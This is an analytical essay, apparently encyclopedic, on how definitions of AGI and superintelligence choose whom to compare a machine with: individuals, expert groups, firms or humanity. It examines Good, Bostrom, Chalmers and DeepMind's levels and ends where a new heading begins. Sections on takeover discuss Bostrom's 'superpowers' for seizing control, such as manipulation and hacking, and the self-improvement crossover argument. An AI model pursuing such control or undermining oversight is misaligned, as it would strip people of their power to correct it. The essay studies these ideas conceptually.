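# Comparison classes in definitions of AGI and superintelligence

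## What it means to define a machine's intelligence by comparison with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine roughly as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition of a hypothetical system at or above human level in the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a machine far more capable than people across nearly all such tasks. Definitions of both terms compare the machine with people, but they differ in which people they use.

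Suppose an AI can beat any chess player, draft a better contract than any lawyer, plan a better synthesis than any chemist, and outperform any individual in the other professions. It then races a large pharmaceutical company to develop a new drug. The company assigns two thousand chemists to the problem, has its lawyers file patents in thirty countries at once, and finishes years ahead. Whether the AI counts as superintelligent depends on whether the definition compares it with individuals or with organizations.

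Suppose an AI outperforms every individual person but loses to a company. Under the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the AI would probably be superintelligent if its lead over individuals were large, because Bostrom's standard is the best human brains. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, uses large groups of human experts as the standard, so the same AI would not qualify. Bostrom's definition also excludes the company. He wrote that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

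Some researchers have tried to avoid the puzzle by leaving people out of the definition. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a universal score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent that would maximise this score is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score as theoretical grounding but still define AGI and superintelligence by comparing machines with humans. Other definitions are based on economic effects. METR mentions world economic growth of 10% and "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such effects also depend on how fast firms adopt a technology and what regulators allow, so they are a poor measure of what the machine itself can do.

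Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure machines against people on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, however, told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. In Gopnik's view, abilities trade off against each other: young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they plan badly. If Gopnik is right, there is no single scale on which a machine could overtake people. This objection seriously weakens an unqualified claim that a machine is "smarter than humans", but has much less force against a claim that specifies the tasks and the people the machine is compared with.

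### The six places in a definition

To make such a claim checkable, someone has to fill in six places.

The *comparison class* is the people, or groups of people, whose performance the AI must match or beat. The *standard* is the point within that class that the AI must reach, such as the median, the 90th percentile or the best member. For example, moving from the median lawyer to the best lawyer changes the standard, while moving from the best lawyer to the best law firm changes the comparison class. The *margin* is how far beyond the standard the AI must be, from "at least equal" to "greatly exceeds".

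The *range of tasks* in definitions of AGI has shrunk. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Common definitions dropped physical tasks after machines kept struggling to handle objects, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained to Scientific American. They now cover roughly the work that a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. An AI can therefore meet many current definitions and still fail the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

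The *AI side* is whatever counts as the AI in the comparison: one running copy, many copies working together, or everything a developer runs. The machine that lost to the drug company was a single copy, and ten thousand copies of the same model might have won.

The last thing to specify is the *conditions*, meaning the time, tools and money each side may use. Changing the time limit alone can reverse the result. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book about superintelligence, gives the example of a Target store protecting its chewing gum. The store can stop a thief as quickly as a person could protect their own gum, but only because the company worked out its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years, and put an employee there. The organisation adds no problem-solving in the moment. If the imagined AI and the drug company had one minute to answer a chemistry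 question, the AI would win easily.

Cost matters as much to the comparison. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1 million in five years, since five fourfold cuts make a factor of 1,024. If a definition requires the AI to cost no more than the human team it is compared with, and that team costs $1 million, the same AI doing the same work equally well would fail the test today and pass it in five years.

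METR's working definition of AGI, which shows all six places, is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even when a complex project lasts for months.

| Place | How METR's definition fills it |
|---|---|
| Comparison class | People who do non-physical work |
| Standard | Expert level |
| Margin | At least equal |
| Range of tasks | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects |
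| AI side | Blank: "AI" could be one copy or a data centre full of them |
| Conditions | Mostly blank: projects may be months long, but there is no limit on the AI's time or cost, and no rule about the experts' tools |

Short definitions typically leave these two blanks. This does little harm in conversation, but it matters a good deal when someone wants to know whether a particular system meets the definition.

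Longer definitions can fill every place and still surprise. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI agents by level, reserves its superintelligence level for an agent that surpasses teams of experts, or the best automated systems, under identical constraints and price caps. The agent must also keep improving itself. The proposal turns the margin into a number. For each family of tasks, testers take the agent's average quality, subtract the experts' average, and divide the difference by its standard error:

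margin = (agent's average − experts' average) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. The agent passes a family if the result reaches a set threshold, such as 2. Its coverage is the share of families it passes.

This is exact, but it measures how confident testers can be that a lead exists, not how large the lead is. Suppose s is 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 point and the agent needs a lead of 2 points. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error drops to 0.1 and a lead of 0.2 points is enough. An agent could therefore clear the margin in every family while outperforming the experts by too little for customers to notice. Bostrom's phrase "much smarter" is vaguer but requires a larger lead.

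### Eight definitions, 1965 to 2026

Definitions that compare machines with people vary widely. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good compared his "ultraintelligent machine" with the cleverest individual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, includes several later definitions. Among them are "high-level machine intelligence", which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used when polling experts, and Ryan Greenblatt's "top-human-expert-dominating AI". The best-known company definitions are in OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*.

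| Year | Source | Term | Comparison class | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | Individual people | The cleverest |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | Individual people | The best brains |
| 2016 | Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | People in most professions | A typical human |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | AGI | "Humans" | Blank |
| 2023 | *Levels of AGI* | AGI, in five levels | Mostly skilled adults | A percentile that rises with the level |
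| 2024 | Greenblatt | Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Human professionals | The best |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI | Well-educated adults | One such adult |
| 2026 | Genewein and colleagues | Superintelligence | Large groups of experts | The best such a group could achieve |

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't reliably indicate a level of ability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building either, separates three uses of "AGI". Weak AGI performs at an average human level, partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI does roughly everything that the most capable people do, without help. "Superintelligence" on its own no longer indicates a level either. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" for everything that American law defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in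 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

### Takeover and the opponents it involves

Much of the interest in these definitions comes from fear of what would happen if a machine met one. In a *takeover*, one or more AIs gain control over humanity's future against people's will. METR uses a broader term, "loss of control", which ranges from people passively giving up oversight to AI systems actively undermining it. A society that let machines run its affairs for convenience might lose control in METR's sense without a takeover.

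*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead over all rivals large enough to achieve complete world domination. A government, a company or an AI could hold such a lead and never use it. The comparison is with all rivals combined, so an actor that is stronger than each rival but would lose if they joined forces does not have this advantage.

Six of the eight definitions in the table compare the AI with single people, and a seventh, OpenAI's, refers only to "humans". In a takeover, however, the AI's opponents would be states, firms and alliances, which have armies and intelligence services, own the data centres, and can put thousands of specialists on one problem for years. An AI could satisfy most of the definitions and still be less capable than these organisations, just as the imagined AI outperformed every employee of the drug company but was less capable than the company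 as a whole. An argument from "it beats every person" to "it could take control from people" needs further premises about how many copies run, how fast they work and how well they cooperate. Those premises may well be true, but showing that an AI meets the definition does not establish them.

Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking, biological research or persuasion may arrive before AGI on any definition. Control over others depends on a fairly short list of tasks, which also includes strategy, weapons research and earning money. An AI that excelled at these tasks but was very bad at poetry or tax law would fail nearly every test in the table, yet it might be more dangerous than one that passed.

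A warning about superintelligence can compare a machine with individual people and then draw a conclusion about all of humanity. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". "Humans" here presumably means people taken one at a time. Whether a thousandfold advantage over one person supports a conclusion about humanity depends on what is being multiplied. If it is speed, one such machine does the work of about a thousand chemists, half as many as the imagined drug company put on its problem. If it is a depth of insight that no number of chemists can add up to, hiring more of them would not help the company.

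## The best human mind: Good, Bostrom and a standard that shifts

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must beat the best chess player at chess, the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels. No real person could do all of this, so Good's test amounts to beating a *composite human*, an imagined person who equals the best human at every task. This composite is still one person, though, and could not do the work of the drug company's two thousand chemists.

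Good considered machines faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative. An ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people at what they did best.

### Why Good needed only one person

Good argued from his definition that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at designing machines, because that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He hoped for such a machine, and opened his article by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

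Good compares the machine with a single person, and only at the start of his argument. He doesn't mention companies, armies or humanity as a whole. If the intelligence explosion follows, later machines will overtake every group too, so it hardly matters that the first one could not.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the reasoning. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. So if humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself.

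The weak point is the phrase "that humans can design", because people design computers in teams. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new chip took about 400 engineers. Suppose a machine outperforms the best of them at every part of the job and does as much work as ten of them. If the team needed two years to design a chip, the machine working alone would need eighty. The team would produce dozens of new chips in that time, even though the machine is better than any individual designer.

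Running more copies could solve this. Four hundred copies, each better than the best engineer, should outdo the original team if they cooperate as well as people do and somebody pays for the computers. A single machine could also join the human team, but if it did the work of ten engineers, it would raise the effort of a team of 400 by only 2.5%. Good's conclusion may still be right, but it needs a premise about the number of machines, which his definition leaves out.

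Good's definition is stronger than his argument requires in another respect, because only skill at designing machines matters to the intelligence explosion. A machine that excelled at this but was hopeless at poetry or negotiation could start the explosion without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

### Chalmers's levels and the distance to a mouse

Chalmers replaced Good's single threshold with three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that AI would probably arrive within centuries, and that AI+ and then AI++ would each follow within decades, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban intervened.

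All three levels compare the machine with individuals. The standard is the average person for AI and the best person for both AI+ and AI++, but AI++ must exceed the best person by a larger margin.

Saying that a machine is "as far beyond" us as we are beyond a mouse requires a scale. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, while accepting that people might dispute this. Even with such a measure, the phrase could mean that the two gaps are equal differences or equal ratios. If, to use invented numbers, the mouse scored 1 and the most intelligent human scored 100, AI++ would start at 199 on the first reading and 10,000 on the second.

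How much this matters depends on how fast machines improve. Chalmers imagines that each machine takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent. Starting from 100, the machines would meet the first reading when they pass 199, after eight generations or 16 years, and the second when they pass 10,000, after 49 generations or 98 years.

In Chalmers's example, though, each machine also runs twice as fast as the one before. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. On that schedule, the two readings are less than six days apart. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but if the explosion happens, almost any margin would give about the same date. The choice of margin matters more if progress is steady, because it can then move the date by most of a century.

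The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different problem in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

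This is a good objection to inferring power from a gap in intelligence alone. It weakens Good's argument less, because that argument depends on a particular skill that elephants lack, the ability to design better minds.

### The Arbital ladder

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, grades a machine one domain at a time.

| Level | Performance within a domain |
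|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | Impossible to do better |

A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The word "optimal" fixes a flaw in Good's definition. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so no machine can far surpass a careful child at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar allowance in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define superintelligence as much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes), wherever there is room to do much better than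 people.

The Arbital entry draws a conclusion about groups from "better than all humans", a phrase that sounds like a comparison with individuals. It holds that a superintelligence's estimates should almost always be *efficient* relative to "every human and human group", meaning that nobody can tell in advance which way an estimate will be wrong. The entry compares this with share prices, since nobody without private information can reliably foresee a 20% rise in Microsoft's stock six months ahead.

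The same idea applies to plans. Suppose the machine is trying to maximise some quantity U, and somebody predicts that it will follow plan A. If we can think of a plan B with a higher expected value of U, the prediction is probably wrong. The machine may not choose B either, since there could be a still better plan that we have missed.

A machine can beat every individual and still not be efficient relative to groups. Suppose a thousand forecasters each miss by about 10 points, independently of one another, while a machine misses by 2. The average of their forecasts will typically miss by only about 10 ÷ √1,000, or 0.3 points. Real forecasters share many of their mistakes, so crowds gain much less from averaging in practice. Still, Arbital's conclusion about groups requires a large lead over individuals, and how large depends on how well the group pools what its members know.

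### Bostrom in 1998 and 2009

Bostrom's 1998 definition keeps Good's comparison with individuals but relaxes the range of tasks slightly, to practically every field. This includes wisdom, social skills and scientific creativity, so a system that was brilliant at calculation but lacked social skills would not qualify. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of. Several networked computers could count as one intellect, but he excluded companies.

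In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) used almost the same standard. The machine had to vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Bostrom then repeated Good's remark about the last invention and gave a reason for it: "by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are".

It is not clear who "we" are. By definition, the machine is better than the best inventor, but a definition about the best brains can't settle whether it can out-invent all the world's inventors, laboratories and firms working at the same time. That is a question of fact. Bostrom knew that people invent things collectively, because earlier in the same essay he discussed how scientific journals, peer review and the patent system improve humanity's joint ability to solve problems.

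The essay does contain facts that might close the gap. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and new copies of a machine can start with everything that earlier copies learned. A machine might also improve itself over weeks or even hours. The argument depends on these reasons to expect a machine to out-invent humanity, although the words "by definition" make them seem optional.

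### The standards in the 2014 book

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term famous. In chapter 2 he offers a tentative definition: a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains" that matter to us. He doesn't specify which humans. In chapter 3 the comparison is with "the best current human minds", and "virtually all domains" becomes "many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks pointed out in a lecture that Bostrom concedes this version is vague. Wilks (2019) explained that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

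Chapter 3 then divides superintelligence into three forms, and the comparison changes with each.

Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The definition says "a human intellect", without "best", so a fast copy of an average student would qualify. That copy would produce average theses quickly but might never produce an excellent one, so it might fall short of the best current minds, which are the standard in Bostrom's general definition. Chalmers would not count it as AI+, because he treats speed and intelligence as separate.

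A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom again uses animals to set the margin, requiring the machine to be at least as superior to us as we are to elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. In chapter 6, he suggests that a superintelligent AI might compare to us as an average human compares to a beetle or a worm. A machine that exceeded us only as much as we exceed chimpanzees would meet the definition in chapter 3 but fall well short of the description in chapter 6.

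The comparison class changes for *collective superintelligence*, a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of "any current cognitive system". Bostrom counts firms, countries and even humankind as cognitive systems, so a collective must outperform far more capable systems than a single machine must. Adding 50% to the world's population would not be enough. Bostrom's example of a large enough collective is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a genius of Einstein's calibre appears at least once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

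A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that so many geniuses would help. Using four lists of significant advances in science and technology, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grown by about as much. On those figures, total output barely changed. He blamed the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. His figures are rough, and lists of famous advances are a poor measure of total scientific output, but the figures are a reason to doubt that a million times as many people would do a million times as much science. This doesn't affect the definition, which depends on what the system achieves, however many people are in it.

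Bostrom also ties the threshold for collectives to the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. He accepts that humanity today might already be close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

In Chapter 4, Bostrom adds two reference points, drawn as horizontal lines on a graph of machine capability over time. The "human baseline" is a representative adult with the information and technology available in developed countries. The "civilization baseline" is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. A machine reaches *strong superintelligence* when it is vastly more intelligent than humanity combined. Bostrom fixes both lines at their 2014 level, so later improvements in education or tools don't raise them.

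A machine could therefore be superintelligent in the sense of chapter 3 while being below the civilization baseline. Bostrom gives a weaker example, a machine that understands text about as well as a ten-year-old but reads extremely fast. He calls it at least weakly superintelligent after it has mastered the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

In chapter 6 Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI gain control of the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. For strategizing, manipulation and hacking, he compares the AI with the agents it has to overcome, such as strategic rivals, the people it is trying to influence, or computer security experts. For the other three, the AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. *Superintelligence 8* applies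 this civilization-wide test to all six in its summary of the book, which is stricter than Bostrom's text.

| Where | Term | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 article | Superintelligence | The best human brains | Much smarter |
| 2009 essay | Superintelligence | The best human brains | Vastly outperforms |
| Book, chapter 2 | Superintelligence | "Humans" | Greatly exceeds |
| Book, chapter 3 | Superintelligence | The best current human minds | Greatly outperforms |
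| Book, chapter 3 | Speed superintelligence | A human intellect | Orders of magnitude faster |
| Book, chapter 3 | Quality superintelligence | Human intelligence | At least the gap between humans and chimpanzees |
| Book, chapter 3 | Collective superintelligence | Any current cognitive system, humankind included | Vastly outperforms |
| Book, chapter 4 | Strong superintelligence | Humanity combined, as of 2014 | Vastly greater |
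| Book, chapter 6 | Three of the six superpowers | The rest of civilization combined | Substantially exceeds |

Bostrom's term "full-blown superintelligence" must mean a good deal more than superintelligence as he defines it in chapter 3, but he doesn't say how much more. He says that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers. He also says that only one agent can have a given superpower at any time, since two agents can't each exceed the rest of the world combined, so two full-blown superintelligences can't exist at once. Yet two laboratories could each build a machine much smarter than the best human minds, and both machines would meet the chapter 3 definition.

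### Katja Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group in 2014, noticed the problem with collectives. She argued that the concept of superintelligence can hardly support interesting conclusions if it refers to one level of ability for a machine and a much higher level for an organisation. Anyone who claims that something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level should, on the face of it, expect something similar when an organisation reaches it.

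Another participant replied that Bostrom's definitions are rough. In this participant's view, Bostrom is concerned that people will build something other than humanity that vastly outperforms the entire human race at arbitrary tasks and that no rival could then stop. He has little interest in the fact that humanity today far surpasses any individual. The participant added that the machine must outperform the people alive when it is built, since a machine built in 2100 that surpassed the humans of 2014 but looked stupid to its contemporaries would be of little interest.

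The reply convincingly explains what worries Bostrom. But if it is right, much of Grace's objection holds, because the definition at the front of the book then describes a much weaker machine than the one the book is about. The point about dates is also awkward, because chapter 4 fixes its baselines at 2014. If people become much more capable before the machine arrives, it could count as strongly superintelligent and still be weaker than the people around it.

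Grace also asked why organisations shouldn't improve themselves explosively if machines would. She thought there were good answers, but that anyone defending the argument had to give one. The book notes that programs are easy to copy and edit, that copies can share memories by exchanging data, and that identical copies with a common goal avoid much of the conflict that slows human groups. Organisations are also hard to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's summary of chapter 4, people put vast effort into improving them, yet the world becomes only around a couple of percent more productive each year, and at 2% a year productivity takes 35 years to double.

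### From the best mind to all of humanity

If Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with individuals and then simply assumed that it could outperform humanity, he would be equivocating. Chapter 4 is his attempt to get from one to the other by argument. He starts from a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the machine is to improve. The *crossover* is the point where the machine contributes more of that effort than everyone else combined.

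In one worked example, Bostrom supposes that people outside the machine supply a constant amount of effort, c, and that the machine becomes easier to improve as its intelligence, I, rises. While the machine contributes almost nothing, its intelligence grows at the rate cI and doubles every 18 months. When it does contribute, its own intelligence is added to the effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the machine is a thousand times more capable. Bostrom offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that real machines will follow the curve.

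The crossover is itself a comparison with a group, because the machine has to match the combined effort of all the people improving it. Suppose they contribute as much as a thousand of the best researchers, and the machine has just drawn level with one such researcher, so that its intelligence is a thousandth of c. According to Bostrom's equation, it needs about thirteen and a half more years to reach the crossover, where the explosion begins, and then only a year and a half to become a thousand times more capable again.

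This calculation treats a thousand researchers as a thousand times as effective as one, which is generous to large teams. It also assumes that nobody can speed up progress by buying more hardware, but Bostrom thinks somebody could. Twice the money buys enough computers to run twice as many copies of the machine. If it runs on an ordinary PC, he estimates, a million dollars would multiply the number of copies by thousands. The thirteen years could then shrink to the time it takes to rent the hardware. Copying a machine that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more.

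In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace set out the argument in ten steps and said she didn't think it held as presented. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that either progress before the crossover would be explosive or the crossover would be close. If Google's engineers made searching 10% faster, for example, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, she calculated that the company would save 0.05% of its staff's working time and its next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. The economist Robin Hanson also doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

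The Google example probably understates what an AI could do. Search is a small part of an engineer's work, whereas a machine that does AI research contributes directly to improving itself. But a commenter on the same post questioned Bostrom's expectation that a new human-level machine would gain quickly by reading everything people had written. The commenter asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have done so while it was learning to read. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet's text, long before the models matched people in general ability, so that source of sudden improvement has largely gone.

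Bostrom therefore does argue from the best human mind to all of humanity, and he doesn't equivocate in his takeover scenario, because the machine there becomes strongly superintelligent before it acts. He does equivocate when he claims in 2009 that superintelligence is by definition better at inventing than "we" are, and when he refers in chapter 6 to "full-blown superintelligence" without explaining it. In both places he treats as part of the concept something he had to argue for in chapter 4. That argument is a forecast, and its most uncertain part is how long a machine that has just surpassed the best human researcher would take to outwork all the others combined.

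## Skilled adults and percentiles: DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Good and Bostrom each set a single threshold, the best human mind. A machine only as good as the second-best lawyer alive would not meet it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind first released in 2023, sets several thresholds instead. Morris and colleagues took the idea from the levels that engineers use to grade self-driving cars.

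Each level applies both to narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and to general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | What the system must match or beat | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Nothing | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
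| 1, Emerging | An unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that moved toy blocks | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | The 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | The 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL·E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4, Virtuoso (now "Exceptional") | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
| 5, Superhuman | All humans, whom it must outperform | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

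Morris and colleagues use the term "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at Level 5. They think Level 2 is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches or exceeds on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most others, so they rated these models Emerging AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the rating as "Competent" narrow AI and not any kind of AGI, perhaps because language models also appear in the narrow column for the few tasks they did well. The 2025 revision of Morris and colleagues' paper kept the rating, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, but the rating still refers to the models of 2023 and doesn't apply to those of late 2026.

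Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high share of tasks but less than 100%, since people also fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent. They don't give a figure, a list of tasks or a benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that generality comes in degrees. They proposed five levels of it in place of "narrow" and "general".

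### Who counts as skilled

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. For reading X-rays, the comparison would presumably be with people trained to read them. The same 50th, 90th and 99th percentile thresholds therefore apply to a comparison class that changes with the task.

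Todd defends this choice on the grounds that employers don't hire people at random. It also greatly affects the result. Suppose one adult in a thousand can read a chest X-ray properly, and all of them do it better than everyone else. The median member of this group is at the 99.95th percentile of all adults. A machine at the 99th percentile of all adults would be worse than everyone in this group, so it would not even reach the Competent level.

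In an earlier version of the paper, Morris and colleagues rate DALL·E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw.

Level 1 compares systems with unskilled humans instead, so the step from Emerging to Competent changes both the comparison class and the rank required within it. In many professions this is probably the largest step between levels. Someone with no legal training can't draft a merger agreement, whereas a median lawyer and a very good one both can.

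DeepMind's later paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems instead with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The systems and the adults would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and testers would report what percentage of the sample each system beats in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. This class suits the test because every adult has these faculties, whereas specialist skills such as law require training that many adults lack. But the resulting percentiles don't compare systems with skilled adults, so a system could reach the 99th percentile in problem solving without matching the median engineer at engineering.

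### What the percentiles are worth

Percentiles give testers and forecasters something to count, but they don't show how far apart two performers are. If ability at a task follows a bell curve among people who have the skill, the 50th percentile is the average, the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and the 99th is 2.33 above it. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these would be scores of 100, 119 and 135.

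Level 5 has no fixed place on this curve, because the score of the best person depends on how many people there are.

| People who have the skill | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 158 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 |

A machine that reaches Level 4 in a skill that only a hundred people have, such as reading some dead language, has almost reached Level 5, but if millions of people have the skill, the machine is still less than halfway from average to best.

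These figures for the best person are much less reliable than those for the 90th percentile, partly because the top score depends more on who happens to be sampled. If testers drew a fresh sample of 10,000 people, the top score would typically move by about 0.3 standard deviations, while the 90th percentile would hardly move. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the top scorer in their sample but settled on the 99th percentile, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

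The other reason is that nobody knows whether the bell curve holds so far out. On a curve with somewhat fatter tails (Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation), the 90th and 99th percentiles are 1.14 and 2.61 standard deviations above the mean, not far from the bell curve's. But the point that only one person in 10,000 exceeds is at 7.5 standard deviations, against 3.7 on the bell curve. An estimate of the best person's ability based on the percentiles that are easy to measure could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

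### Ten skills and the composite human

The levels require more breadth than they seem to. Suppose a general Expert system has to reach the 90th percentile in ten skills. One person in ten does so in any given skill. If the skills were independent, the share of people who did so in all ten would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, and there are only about eight billion people. If nine of the ten skills were enough, one person in 110 million would qualify, or about 75 people in the world.

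Real skills are not independent. In the standard psychological model, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises, a general factor sits above the separate abilities, so a person who is good at one tends to be good at others. To see how much this matters, suppose that any two of the ten skills have the same correlation, r, and that it comes entirely from one shared factor. The share of people at the 90th percentile in all ten is then

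share = ∫ φ(g) × Φ((√r × g − 1.28) ÷ √(1 − r))¹⁰ dg

where g is a person's position on the shared factor, φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the proportion of the curve that lies below x.

| Correlation between any two skills | People at the 90th percentile in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 620 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

A person with this much breadth probably wouldn't exist without any correlation, but a large university could find one on campus if the correlation were moderate. The system would still have more breadth than 99.8% of people.

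The overlap between top performers is probably smaller for professional skills. Surgeons and tax lawyers each need years of training to enter their comparison class. Hardly anyone belongs to both classes, so hardly anyone can be in the top tenth of both, however strongly the underlying talents are correlated.

Even a Competent AGI would match an imaginary person who is a middling lawyer, chemist, programmer, translator and accountant all at once. This composite person is more skilled at each higher level, and at Level 5 the machine has to outperform that person, as in Good's definition.

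This kind of breadth could be very valuable. A drug company's chemists and patent lawyers need to talk to each other, and it may take them months to discover that a promising compound belongs to someone else. A single system that was only average at both jobs might notice immediately. But the levels don't specify how many copies of the system are running, so a rating alone doesn't show whether it could compete with the company.

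### The level DeepMind plans for

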